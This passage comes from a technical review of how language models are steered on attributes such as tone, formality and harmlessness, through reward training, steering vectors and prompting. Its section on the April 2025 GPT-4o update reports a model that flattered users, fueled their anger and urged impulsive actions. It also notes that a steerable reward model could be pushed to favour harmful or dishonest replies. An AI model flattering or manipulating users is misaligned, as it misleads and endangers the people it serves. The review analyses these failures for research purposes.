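A prompt for MAESTRO begins with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Training uses these percentages only as weights and doesn't penalize the model for missing a particular level of either attribute. Changing the weights can still produce sensible gradations. When a user asks which animals to hunt for fun, the model lists some if all the weight is on helpfulness, adds advice about licenses and local laws if the weights are equal, and refuses if all the weight is on harmlessness.

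The model also had some control over a pair of attributes it had not practiced together. When only the attribute names in the prompt changed, its replies covered four to five times the range that the untrained base model covered with the same prompts. Training gave more control than prompting alone in this test, but the base model was Llama 2, from 2023, and a current assistant might respond better to percentages.

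### Paintings labelled with merits and faults

All of these methods require an existing reward model for each attribute, and none of the experiments replaces attribute feedback with overall preferences while keeping everything else fixed. Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preference*, come closer to making that comparison, using image generators. They worked with painting experts to draw up 246 pairs of merits and faults under seven headings, such as composition, color and brushwork. An automated agent then labelled 10,277 paintings. For example, a painting might be labelled with a circular composition as a merit and an ambiguous center as a fault. The labels record that a quality is present, but not how strongly.

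An overall pair would force a picture with both merits and faults to count entirely as a winner or a loser. Meng and colleagues' method, CPO (complex preference optimization), instead makes a winner and a loser from the same picture:

1. An image generator learns to produce the paintings from their descriptions and labels. This copy becomes the expert.
2. The program adds noise to a painting, and the expert predicts the noise several times with different labels in its input.
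3. From these predictions the program calculates a better direction, which moves toward the merits and away from the faults, and a worse direction, which exaggerates the painting's full set of labels.
4. A second generator, which sees only the description, learns to move closer to the better prediction and further from the worse one.

The better direction uses the same exaggeration as AlignDiff's planner, but away from the prediction for the faults instead of the prediction without a target. The last step uses a modified DPO loss. In the standard loss, the push away from the worse prediction strengthens as the model moves away from it and can outweigh the pull toward the better one, so Meng and colleagues rescale the two to equal strength.

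To test the labels, they also trained the generator on simplified versions of the same feedback. The table gives the average number of faults the agent found per image, and scores from ImageReward, a model trained to predict people's overall preferences:

| Training signal | Faults per image | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5.84 | 0.518 |
| One score averaged over the seven headings | 5.84 | 0.519 |
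| Win or lose under each heading | 5.27 | 0.930 |
| Separate merits and faults | 5.18 | 0.931 |

Averaging everything into one score removed the benefit. Most of the gain came from replacing the single score with a verdict on each aspect, and the 246 detailed pairs added little more. The "win or lose" version still separates seven aspects of the picture, so it is not an overall comparison.

Ordinary DPO, which learns from overall preferences between pairs of images, left 5.79 faults per image, compared with 5.18 for CPO. With FLUX, a different image generator, the figures were 4.40 for DPO and 3.78 for CPO. CPO also uses an expert model to guide each step, so the attribute labels may not account for the whole difference.

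The fault counts are partly circular, because the agent that counted the faults also labelled the training data. As a separate check, ten people with a background in art or design compared images from 150 prompts under the seven headings. With FLUX, they preferred CPO's images to DPO's 84% of the time. With the other generator, they preferred CPO's 63.5% of the time after both versions had received extra training against bad images.

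The experiment tests whether attribute feedback produces better paintings. The finished generator takes only a description, so a user has no setting for bolder brushwork, and nobody checked whether the generator could follow a request for it.

### Ratings and preferences for the same replies

A fair comparison requires both kinds of feedback on the same outputs. The NVIDIA team behind HelpSteer collected this for text in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024). Annotators rated two replies to each prompt on the five HelpSteer attributes, then chose the better reply and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The researchers removed cases in which annotators disagreed widely or canceled each other out, leaving 7,118 pairs.

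The preferences captured some differences that the five-level rating scale was too coarse to show. Annotators consistently preferred one reply in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

Wang and colleagues tried three ways of learning from the preferences. Let $\Delta$ be the preferred reply's score minus the other's, $\sigma$ the Bradley-Terry function that turns this gap into a probability, and $m$ the stated strength from 1 to 3:

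| Method | Penalty | Penalty for $\Delta = 1$, $m = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Direction only | $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$ | 0.31 |
| Strength as a required gap | $-\log \sigma(\Delta - m)$ | 2.13 |
| Strength as a multiplier | $-m \log \sigma(\Delta)$ | 0.94 |

They tested each reward model on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs in which one reply is known to be better. The score is the percentage of correct choices, averaged over four categories:

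| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Preferences, direction only | 91.5 |
| Preferences, strength as a required gap | 91.5 |
| Preferences, strength as a multiplier | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences with strength as a multiplier | 93.7 |

The best model trained on ratings and the best trained on preferences performed nearly equally well, and using both did slightly better. Preference strength helped only when used as a multiplier. This is some evidence for asking people how strong their preferences are, but only for overall preferences, like those measured by Wilde and colleagues' slider.

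The annotators had also explained their choices in writing, and Wang and colleagues used these explanations to train models to write a comparison before naming the better reply. These models scored 88.1, lower than the 90.0 scored by models trained to name the better reply without an explanation. Free-form explanations in a small dataset may be harder to learn from than the single named feature in Basu and colleagues' driving study.

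RewardBench measures whether a reward model gives the better reply a higher score. Ratings of complexity and verbosity could be irrelevant to that task but still essential for letting a user adjust those attributes. Wang and colleagues also trained language models with their best reward model, but they again evaluated general helpfulness, so the study provides no evidence about steerability.

### Reward models steered by example pairs

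Training a separate reward for each attribute requires someone to choose the attributes in advance. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) introduces ICRM, a reward model that users steer with examples instead. ICRM takes several pairs of replies with the preferred one marked, then scores new replies by the standard those choices imply. Nobody has to put the standard into words, and the model needs no retraining when the examples change.

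ICRM gives each reply two numbers, one for quality and one for confidence. The quality numbers serve as Bradley-Terry scores, and the confidence numbers set how certain the model is of the resulting probability. A penalty in training keeps it from becoming too certain and weakens as the number of examples $N$ grows. With the setting the researchers chose, the ideal probability for the preferred reply is

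$$\frac{1 + 10N}{2 + 10N}$$

This is 0.92 with one example and 0.99 with eight. The penalty improved the model's response to mixed examples, reducing the average error with 32 examples from 25 percentage points to 10.

Hong and colleagues measured that error by reversing the labels on a share of the examples, from none to all of them in steps of 10%, and counting how often the model followed the reversed preference on new pairs. A perfectly calibrated model would follow it 30% of the time when 30% of the examples were reversed. On moral dilemmas, ICRM was off by an average of 9.9 percentage points with eight examples and 7.6 with 64. This method gives graded control over how often the model prefers each side, but it doesn't make any single reply 30% more cautious.

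Learning an attribute from examples that don't name it takes many examples. On RM-Bench, another test of choosing the better reply, ICRM's accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary reward model scored 70.2% with no examples, so the examples brought little benefit for a widely shared standard. They were more useful for unusual standards. When every example favored the more harmful or dishonest reply, ICRM agreed with that reversed preference up to 89% of the time. A company that let users supply such examples would need other safeguards.

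A steerable reward model only scores replies, so a language model must still be trained to write them. Hong and colleagues trained one on ICRM's scores for mathematics, with correct and incorrect solutions as the examples. It solved 53.8% of test problems, compared with 51.4% after training on an ordinary reward model. They did not train a language model whose style users could adjust with examples.

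### Thumbs-up data and the April 2025 ChatGPT update

A signal of overall approval can affect how a deployed assistant behaves, as happened with ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later.

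OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Like an overall preference between two replies, a thumbs-up doesn't record whether the user liked the answer because it was right or because it was flattering.

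OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Changing the weights on reward signals can reverse which behavior training rewards, even if the signals themselves stay the same. OpenAI did not publish its weights, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a frank reply scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.4 and 1.0. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the frank reply wins by 0.84 to 0.52. With equal weights, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.60.

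The case is weaker evidence about the effect of the thumbs-up data alone, because the same update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has not reported a comparison with a version trained with every change except the thumbs-up data, which would show how much that data mattered.

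The case also doesn't show that separate rewards prevent the problem, because OpenAI already had several. No test in its release process tracked sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI said it would add a test for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a release.

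## Steering a model while it generates

The language models described so far learned in training to respond to attribute levels, weights or preferences. Other methods leave a trained model's parameters unchanged and alter its calculations as it generates text. A developer can then add an adjustable control for a new attribute without retraining the model, as long as someone can supply examples of the attribute or name it.

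### Making a steering vector

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is a direction in the space of these numbers. The simplest way to find one, known as difference of means, has four steps:

1. Collect pairs of texts in which one text shows more of the attribute than the other.
2. Run the model on each text and record its activations at one layer.
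3. Average the activations for the texts with more of the attribute ($\mu_+$) and for those with less ($\mu_-$), and subtract the second average from the first.
4. While the model writes, add the resulting direction to its activations $h$ at that layer, multiplied by a strength setting $\alpha$.

$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad \tilde h = h + \alpha\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

For the experiments in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, a language model wrote 72 pairs of replies for each of 500 concepts. Both replies in a pair answered the same instruction, but only one expressed the concept. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) made a conciseness vector from 540 pairs of instructions. The instructions in each pair were identical except that one ended with a phrase such as "Be concise". The researchers recorded the activations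 just before the model began its reply.

Pairs like these serve as attribute comparisons, and difference of means is a linear learner trained on them. Suppose a linear model scores a text as $w \cdot h$, a weighted sum of its activations. If $d_i$ is the difference in activations within pair $i$, the Bradley-Terry penalty for that pair is $-\log \sigma(w \cdot d_i)$. When training starts with all the weights at zero, every label has a predicted probability of 0.5, and the first update moves $w$ in the direction

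$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i = \mu_+ - \mu_- = v$$

A steering vector is therefore an attribute-strength model after one step of training. Further steps would concentrate on the pairs the model still ranks wrongly, but they may add little. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) steered models toward emotions such as joy and anger, using either difference-of-means vectors or vectors from fully trained linear classifiers. Neither kind was consistently better.

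The steering strength acts as the grade. If $w$ is the steering vector scaled to length 1, adding $\alpha w$ raises the score $w \cdot h$ by $\alpha$. A developer could make "slightly" mean 2 and "much" mean 6. But the pairs give only an order, so someone has to choose these numbers by reading the results, and they don't carry over between models. Kang and colleagues settled on strengths of 4 to 8 for two Llama models and 40 to 80 for two Qwen models. The models' vectors differ greatly in size.

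### Labels that mix two attributes

Suppose activations had only two dimensions, formality and length, and someone labelled four pairs of texts for formality. In every pair, the more formal text is 2 units higher on formality. It is also 2 units longer in three pairs and 2 units shorter in the fourth. The average difference is (2, 1), so a developer who uses this vector to raise formality by 2 also raises length by 1. All four labels are correct, and adding a thousand more pairs in the same proportions would not change the vector.

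One remedy is to balance the pairs. Keeping one pair in which the formal text is longer and one in which it is shorter gives (2, 0), at the cost of half the data. Another is to remove the shared component. If $u = (0, 1)$ is the direction for length, then

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u)\,u = (2, 1) - (0, 1) = (2, 0)$$

The developer needs a second set of labelled pairs to find the length direction, and that direction may itself be contaminated. Subtracting it can also remove part of the wanted attribute. For example, formal English is longer partly because it uses "do not" instead of "don't", so subtracting length can remove some of the formality.

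The loss depends on how much the two attributes overlap inside the model. Suppose the model's true direction for formality is (0.8, 0.6), where the second coordinate is length. Removing the length component leaves (0.8, 0), which raises the formality score by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 instead of the full vector's 1. In general, if the cosine between the two directions is $c$, removing the length component removes a share $c^2$ of the effect, which is 36% here and 81% when the cosine is 0.9. The developer can increase the strength to compensate, but restoring the full effect in this example requires a 25% larger total change to the activations.

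Some methods apply the same subtraction to the activations instead of the vector. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) includes one that removes an attribute's direction from the model's activations throughout generation. This suppresses the attribute but has no strength setting, so a user could turn the attribute off but not adjust it by degrees.

### Predicting which vectors will work

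Steering works well for some attributes and hardly at all for others. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) asked whether one could predict this from the training pairs. They made steering vectors for 38 sets of multiple-choice questions about personality, truthfulness and safety, and tested them on six models. They measured steerability as the slope of the model's preference for the desired answer against steering strength.

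The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the gap between the two groups of texts with the variation inside each group:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{\text{total variance}_+ + \text{total variance}_-}$$

For the vector (2, 1), the numerator is 5. If each group has a variance of 1 in each dimension, the ratio is 5/4, or 1.25. If the variance is 4 in each dimension, the ratio is 5/16, or about 0.31. Across all the models and datasets, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with the slope, which accounts for about 58% of the variation. A developer could therefore use the ratio to discard unpromising vectors before steering a model.

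A simulation by Bhattarai and Alhanai suggests a reason. They built activations from a known attribute direction plus other features, and the ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the steering vector matched the true direction. The other features were active at random, so more data would average them out. The simulation doesn't cover features that vary systematically with the label, like length in the formality example.

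In that case, a worse vector can even have a better diagnostic score. A second measure in the study, which predicts nearly as well, is the average cosine between the vector and the difference within each pair. For the four formality pairs it is 0.79. If the formal text had been longer in all four, the vector would be (2, 2) and the average cosine would be 1, but the vector would raise length as much as formality. Clean separation predicts a strong effect on whatever attributes vary with the labels, including ones nobody meant to label.

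The slope is also an average over many questions, so it can hide inputs that respond weakly or in reverse. A reversal could arise, for example, with a pair in which the formal text is 1 unit more formal and 3 units shorter than the informal one. The dot product of (1, −3) with the vector (2, 1) is −1, so the vector ranks the pair in the wrong order. Adding a small multiple of the vector to the informal text's activations then moves them further from the formal text's activations.

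### How far the dial can turn

Banayeeanzade and colleagues measured the effects of increasing the steering strength. In one test on Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o judged whether each reply expressed the requested emotion and scored its fluency from 1 to 5. The unsteered model's replies scored 5.0 for fluency.

| Method | Setting | Replies with the target emotion | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | Medium | 84.6% | 4.7 |
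| Prompt with examples | High | 87.3% | 4.6 |
| Vector added at two middle layers | 3 | 50.3% | 4.8 |
| Vector added at two middle layers | 5 | 74.5% | 4.3 |
| Vector added at every layer | 0.55 | 72.7% | 4.5 |
| Vector added at every layer | 0.80 | 92.4% | 2.4 |

Prompting produced the emotion more reliably than the vectors did at any setting that kept the text fluent. However, asking for high rather than medium intensity in the prompt made little difference, while the vectors' effect rose steadily with their strength. The percentages are the share of replies that showed the emotion, so they are only a rough guide to its intensity in each reply.

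Steering at two middle layers had a useful effect at strengths from about 1 to 8. When the vector was applied at every layer, the useful range was about 0.2 to 0.8, and the text was already breaking down near the top of that range. A strong vector probably produces activations unlike any that the later layers received in training.

The steering also failed to carry over from one kind of question to another. With the every-layer vector at 0.55, the model showed the target emotion in most of its free writing, but chose it only 1.7% of the time when it had to pick its current emotion from a list. With the vector at two layers and a strength of 5, it chose the target from the list 98.6% of the time.

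Fine-tuning on emotional text did about as well as the stronger two-layer vector, with 73.5% of replies on target and a fluency of 4.8. But the researchers controlled its intensity through the number of training steps, so each level would require a separate copy of the model. DPO got 57.8% of replies on target, and its effect changed unpredictably with more training.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and AxBench

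AxBench, published in 2025 by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, is the usual reference point for such comparisons. It tests prompting, fine-tuning and changes to activations on 500 concepts. According to its subtitle, even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders, which many researchers had hoped would supply ready-made steering directions.

AxBench uses a language model to score each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it incorporates the concept, its relevance to the instruction, and its fluency, then takes the harmonic mean. Scores of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. In a check with five people, the model's scores correlated with theirs at 0.58, about as closely as the people's scores correlated with one another.

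Newer methods have since beaten prompting on AxBench's own scores. One is A-PSR, which learns to imitate the effect of a prompt inside the model and varies its strength from token to token. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* answers these results with SteerScope, its broader set of tests, which covers 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models. The table shows five of them on the smaller model, each at the setting with the best overall score. All figures are changes on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with the unsteered model:

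| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| RePS, a vector learned by preference optimization | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

RePS and difference of means both learn from pairs of replies with and without the concept, so the large gap between them comes from how they learn. RePS trains its vector to make the model favor the reply that expresses the concept, whereas difference of means computes its vector without measuring the effect on what the model writes. However, difference of means, the simpler method, keeps a relatively large share of its effect when only a few pairs are available.

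To summarize side effects, the researchers rescaled eleven measures to the same range and averaged the losses. A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.20 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with average losses of 0.11 and 0.12, or 11% and 12% of the range. No method that changes activations had a stronger effect than the prompt without also having larger side effects. For methods with a strength setting, the effect and side effects generally rose together.

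This result holds even when the eleven measures are weighted unequally. The researchers tried a million random weightings for each model. In more than 99.8% of them, no other method beat the prompt on both effect and side effects. That figure fell to about 90% when a few measures received most of the weight.

The comparison is less informative about graded control. SteerScope tests each prompt at a single strength, so it can't show whether "slightly" and "much" in a prompt would give a user the same range as a dial. Its concepts also come from a list of features inside Gemma 2, and the instructions for creating the training pairs and prompts called for the concept even where it didn't fit. Some loss of relevance was therefore part of the task, unlike with a request for a slightly more formal reply.

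The same vectors also had larger side effects on unfamiliar inputs. With prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, difference of means expressed the concept as strongly as it had in English, but the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. A developer who checked only for the attribute would have missed both increases.

Weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests. On the smaller model, some vectors raised accuracy on general-knowledge questions, and reversing them removed the gain or lowered accuracy. This dependence on direction suggests that the gains came from entanglement between particular concepts and particular abilities, rather than from any small disturbance.

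### SteeringSafety's measure of entanglement

Siu and colleagues use the word entanglement for all the changes that steering causes outside its target. (In the terms used here, this is the total size of the side effects.) If $y_d$ is the score on test $d$ before steering, $y'_d$ is the score afterwards, and there are $n$ tests outside the target, then

$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_d (y'_d - y_d)^2}$$

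Suppose steering changes three such scores by 0.02, −0.02 and 0.30. The entanglement is 0.17, higher than the average absolute change of 0.11, because squaring gives large changes more weight. Squaring also counts improvements as side effects. If one score rises by 0.30 and another falls by 0.30, the entanglement is 0.30, while SteerScope's average would be zero. A user who asked for only one change might want to know about both the rise and the fall.

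Siu and colleagues used five methods to steer three models on refusal, hallucination or bias, then tested the models on behaviors they hadn't targeted. All five methods substantially changed these other behaviors, in the largest cases by tens of percentage points. Social behaviors such as flattery were the most vulnerable. Steering against hallucination also shifted which political opinions the models agreed with, to the right in one case and to the left in another, so a developer can't assume that a side effect found in one model will be the same in the next.

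### Combining conciseness with a choice of language

When a user's target vector covers several attributes, the simplest approach is to add several steering vectors. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of $c$, adding the first with strength $\alpha$ changes the second attribute's score by $\alpha c$. With a strength of 6 and a cosine of 0.1, the score changes by 0.6. Perpendicular vectors don't interfere at the layer where they are added, but later layers can still mix their effects.

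Kang and colleagues tested this by asking four models questions in English and steering them to answer briefly in another language. They added each vector at the layer where it had worked best alone, which in Llama 3.1 8B was layer 6 for language and layer 14 for conciseness. Earlier researchers had found that several vectors interfered with each other when they were summed and added at a single point in the model.

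The two vectors were nearly perpendicular, but adding them together generally worked less well than a prompt asking for the language and a brief answer. Results also varied widely between languages. Kang and colleagues point to a slight overlap between the vectors at later layers, which was larger for languages that the model splits into more tokens. That explanation is doubtful, because they added both vectors at earlier layers, where the overlap was close to zero. Vectors may need to be perpendicular to combine well, but here that wasn't enough.

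The study's conciseness score is one minus the ratio of the steered reply's length to the unsteered reply's length. A reply cut by 90% scores 0.9, so the best setting is the one that cuts most while staying relevant. This suits a test of whether steering works, but that setting would cut too much for a user who asked for "slightly more concise" replies. One of the study's successful examples is a German reply to a question about how vaccines protect individuals and communities and what herd immunity is. The reply says that vaccines protect against infection and that without infection there is no illness or pain, but it doesn't mention herd immunity.

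### Amplifying a written instruction

Two other methods adjust how strongly a model follows a written instruction, so they need no labelled pairs. The first changes attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the next one. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) adds a constant $B$ to the attention scores of the instruction's tokens, which multiplies their weight by $e^B$ before the model rescales all the weights to add up to 1. An instruction that normally receives 10% of the attention gets 23% at $B = 1$, 45% at $B = 2$ and 69% at $B = 3$.

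Across 15 tasks, boosting attention to the instruction matched or beat both prompting alone and steering vectors, without the collapse in fluency that the vectors caused. But Guardieiro and colleagues show with a simplified mathematical model that a large boost leaves too little attention for the rest of the prompt, so the reply can follow the instruction but no longer address the question. A single boost also strengthens everything in the instruction, including any second attribute it mentions.

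The second method changes the probabilities of the next token directly. Zhang and colleagues, whose sliders appeared earlier as an example of measuring slopes, run the model with and without a phrase such as "Be friendly" and scale the difference:

$$\log p_\lambda = \log p_{\text{without}} + \lambda\,(\log p_{\text{with}} - \log p_{\text{without}})$$

The program then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. AlignDiff's robot planner exaggerates its predictions in the same way, with a setting equivalent to $\lambda = 2.5$. Suppose a greeting can begin only with "Hello" or "Hey", and the phrase raises the probability of "Hey" from 0.2 to 0.5:

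| Slider setting $\lambda$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Hey" | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The step from 1 to 2 adds 0.30, but the step from 2 to 3 adds only 0.14 because a probability cannot exceed 1. This may partly explain why the sliders stopped having more effect at around 3.3.

On average, this method had about twice the slope of a level written into the prompt. Its slope was steeper on 29 of the 35 attributes tested by one count in the paper, and on 30 by another. It kept its advantage when several sliders were active, but control weakened under both methods. Its slope fell from 0.74 with one attribute to 0.43 with three, while the prompt's fell from 0.45 to 0.26.

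The new method did worse on five attributes: agreeable, friendly, generous, warm and active. The first four describe pleasantness, which assistants already show in most replies. Banayeeanzade and colleagues likewise found that models start out highly agreeable, which leaves little room to steer upward. Limited room can't be the whole explanation, because writing the level into the prompt did move these attributes. For "friendly", the slope was 0.34 with the prompt and 0.10 with the new method.

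The method also takes more computation than ordinary generation, which needs one calculation per token. It needs one for each slider or on/off switch plus two more, so three sliders require five calculations per token, though these can run in parallel. The developer must also have access to the model's probabilities. Zhang and colleagues used an open model, Qwen3-8B.

They also gave the sliders to 12 people, who tried to reproduce target texts such as an apologetic email to a client. Each text had four required qualities. With the new interface, people's versions met 3.61 of the four on average, compared with 3.31 when they typed requests to the same model in a chat. Participants could also use menus and on/off switches, but they made 86% of their adjustments with sliders. One participant complained that when she asked the chat model for shorter text, it cut the text to about 20% of its length,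 when she wanted half.

This is some of the most direct evidence that people benefit from setting the size of a change themselves, but it doesn't isolate that benefit, because the new interface also suggested attributes, highlighted the words each slider had affected, and kept a map of earlier drafts. People still had to learn what the settings meant. For an attribute such as "professional", one participant first moved the slider to its maximum to see how far it went.

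## Tests of whether one attribute can change without the others

When a user asks a language model to make a text harder to read, the text often also becomes more formal. An auditor can measure this in a finished model by requesting changes to some attributes and scoring all of them, without knowing how its developers trained it. Chang and colleagues did this for text rewriting. They measured steering error and divided it into mistakes in the size of the requested change and side effects on other attributes.

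### An audit of 2,048 rewriting requests

The study used 64 source texts from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and television recaps, with 32 generated requests for each. A request named three of the four attributes (reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary diversity and length), with "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones. It also included an instruction to change nothing else, even if the result sounded awkward. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and included open models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families.

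Larger models made changes closer to the target size. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.455 for Llama 3.1 70B. Some miscalibration is unavoidable because the models had no definition of how large a change "slightly" meant.

Side effects hardly shrank as models got larger. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median orthogonality, 0.718, which means a typical rewrite moved about 46 degrees away from the requested direction. Moving in a random direction in four dimensions would give a median of about 0.91. Llama's median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for attribute levels picked at random. GPT-4.1 had a slightly lower steering error, 0.429.

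When a request covered reading difficulty but not formality, Llama 3.3 70B tended to raise both. Its median steering error was also higher when the user wanted the two to move in opposite directions, as in "harder to read but less formal", than when the user wanted them to move in the same direction (0.535 versus 0.404). The largest GPT, Qwen and DeepSeek models in the audit showed a similar gap.

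Several attributes were already correlated in the source texts, so the rewrites might have inherited those correlations. To check, Chang and colleagues took a large set of rewrites by Llama 3.1 8B and predicted each rewrite's attribute scores from its source text and the request. If the model had added no pattern of its own, the prediction errors for different attributes should have been uncorrelated. They were correlated, and for many pairs of attributes the correlation had the opposite sign from the one in the source texts. This small test suggests that the model itself links the attributes, though it can't show what in the model's training created the link.

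### Prompt wording and repeated attempts

Chang and colleagues tried eight wordings of the requests on Llama 3.1 8B. In one, the model had to propose its edits before rewriting, and others added concrete advice, such as using fewer contractions. Adding advice and dropping the instruction to change nothing else cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. Orthogonality, which is higher when there are more side effects, stayed high with every wording, although some prompts with that instruction lowered it a little. The instruction therefore seems to reduce side effects slightly while limiting the changes the user wants.

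They also let the model try several times and kept the rewrite with the lowest steering error. With four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median error of 0.404, lower than any model's error on a single attempt. Each further doubling of the attempts lowered the error by at most 0.031, so even 128 attempts could not bring it below about 0.25. Small models can evidently produce better-targeted rewrites than they usually do, but finding them this way takes a lot of compute.

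### Training on the steering error

Reinforcement learning might make those rare rewrites more common. Chang and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with only two attributes, reading difficulty and formality. Each training request named one of them, and the model wrote 64 rewrites for each request. The researchers kept the eight with the lowest steering error and the eight with the highest, and trained the model to favor the low-error group. An extra term in the training objective pushed two rewrites' probabilities further apart when their errors differed more.

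The table gives average scores on 1,024 requests about texts the model had not seen in training. This task is easier than the main audit because it has two attributes and one requested change, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

| Version of the model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
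| Trained on full steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on the full error cut that error by 60%, to well below the best of 128 attempts by the untrained model. Orthogonality, the share of the model's changes that affected attributes it wasn't asked to change, did not improve, but its starting value was misleadingly low. The untrained model's average miscalibration was 0.986, close to the score for copying the text, so it was barely changing the texts. After training, it made most of the requested change with about the same share of unwanted change, so the unwanted changes probably grew in absolute size while the total error fell.

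Rewarding only one component made the other worse. Rewarding only orthogonality gave a miscalibration of 1.463, which is worse than returning the text unchanged. Chang and colleagues conjecture that this happens because a wide range of behavior earns the same reward. For example, when the request is for a harder text and only miscalibration counts, every rewrite at the right difficulty earns the same reward, whatever its formality, so the model can use stiff, formal vocabulary to get there. If only orthogonality counts, any rewrite that leaves formality alone earns full reward, even if it is far too hard or easier than the original.

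They also gave the trained model requests that changed both attributes at once, which it had not practiced:

| Average orthogonality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Both attributes in the same direction | 0.216 | 0.322 |
| Attributes in opposite directions | 0.330 | 0.317 |
| Gap | 0.114 | 0.005 |

The gap shrank mainly because results on requests in the same direction worsened by 0.106, while results on requests in opposite directions improved by only 0.013. Chang and colleagues read the smaller gap as a sign that the model had learned to control the two attributes more independently. But practice with single changes may have weakened the model's tendency to raise both attributes together, which had helped when a user wanted more of both.

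In one example, the trained model did make a chatty Reddit post both more formal and slightly easier to read, as requested. The untrained model made the post more formal by using longer words, raising the average from 1.1 to 1.7 syllables per word, which adds 7.1 school grades in the Flesch-Kincaid formula. The trained model raised the average only to 1.4, which adds 3.5 grades, and cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5, which subtracts 3.9. The researchers picked this example for its large improvement, so it isn't typical, but it shows that a model can make text more formal without making it harder to read.

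### Two styles in one prompt

In a January 2026 study, Labroo and colleagues paired six attributes that earlier research treats as distinct: humor with persuasiveness, clarity with politeness, and formality with assertiveness. Three open models wrote arguments, continued stories and turned structured data into prose, with each attribute at five levels. GPT-4.1 judged the outputs. The table gives some of the average correlations between requested and judged order for stories.

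| Model | Attribute tested | Requested alone | Second attribute at a constant level | Second attribute at random levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Clarity, with politeness | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Politeness, with clarity | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | Humor, with persuasiveness | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 14B | Humor, with persuasiveness | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
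| Qwen3 14B | Formality, with assertiveness | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3 14B | Assertiveness, with formality | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The same two attributes can interfere with each other in one model and hardly at all in another, as humor and persuasiveness did in Llama and Qwen. Interference can also be stronger in one direction. In Gemma's stories, asking for politeness disrupted clarity far more than asking for clarity disrupted politeness.

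Most of Gemma's loss of control over clarity appeared when the requested politeness was the same in all five outputs, so variation in politeness can't be the main reason. For arguments, Gemma's correlation for clarity was 0.52 when the prompt requested only clarity, 0.24 when it also set politeness to 0, the lowest level, and −0.16 when it set politeness to 4. These results suggest two separate effects, because the first drop may reflect difficulty in following two instructions at once, while the second depends on how much politeness the prompt requested, which looks more like entanglement.

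Clarity was hard to control even when it was the only attribute being controlled. In arguments, Llama's correlation for clarity was −0.02, about what random ordering would give. Models that nearly always write clearly may produce five outputs that differ little in clarity, which makes them hard for a judge to rank.

### Training for warmth

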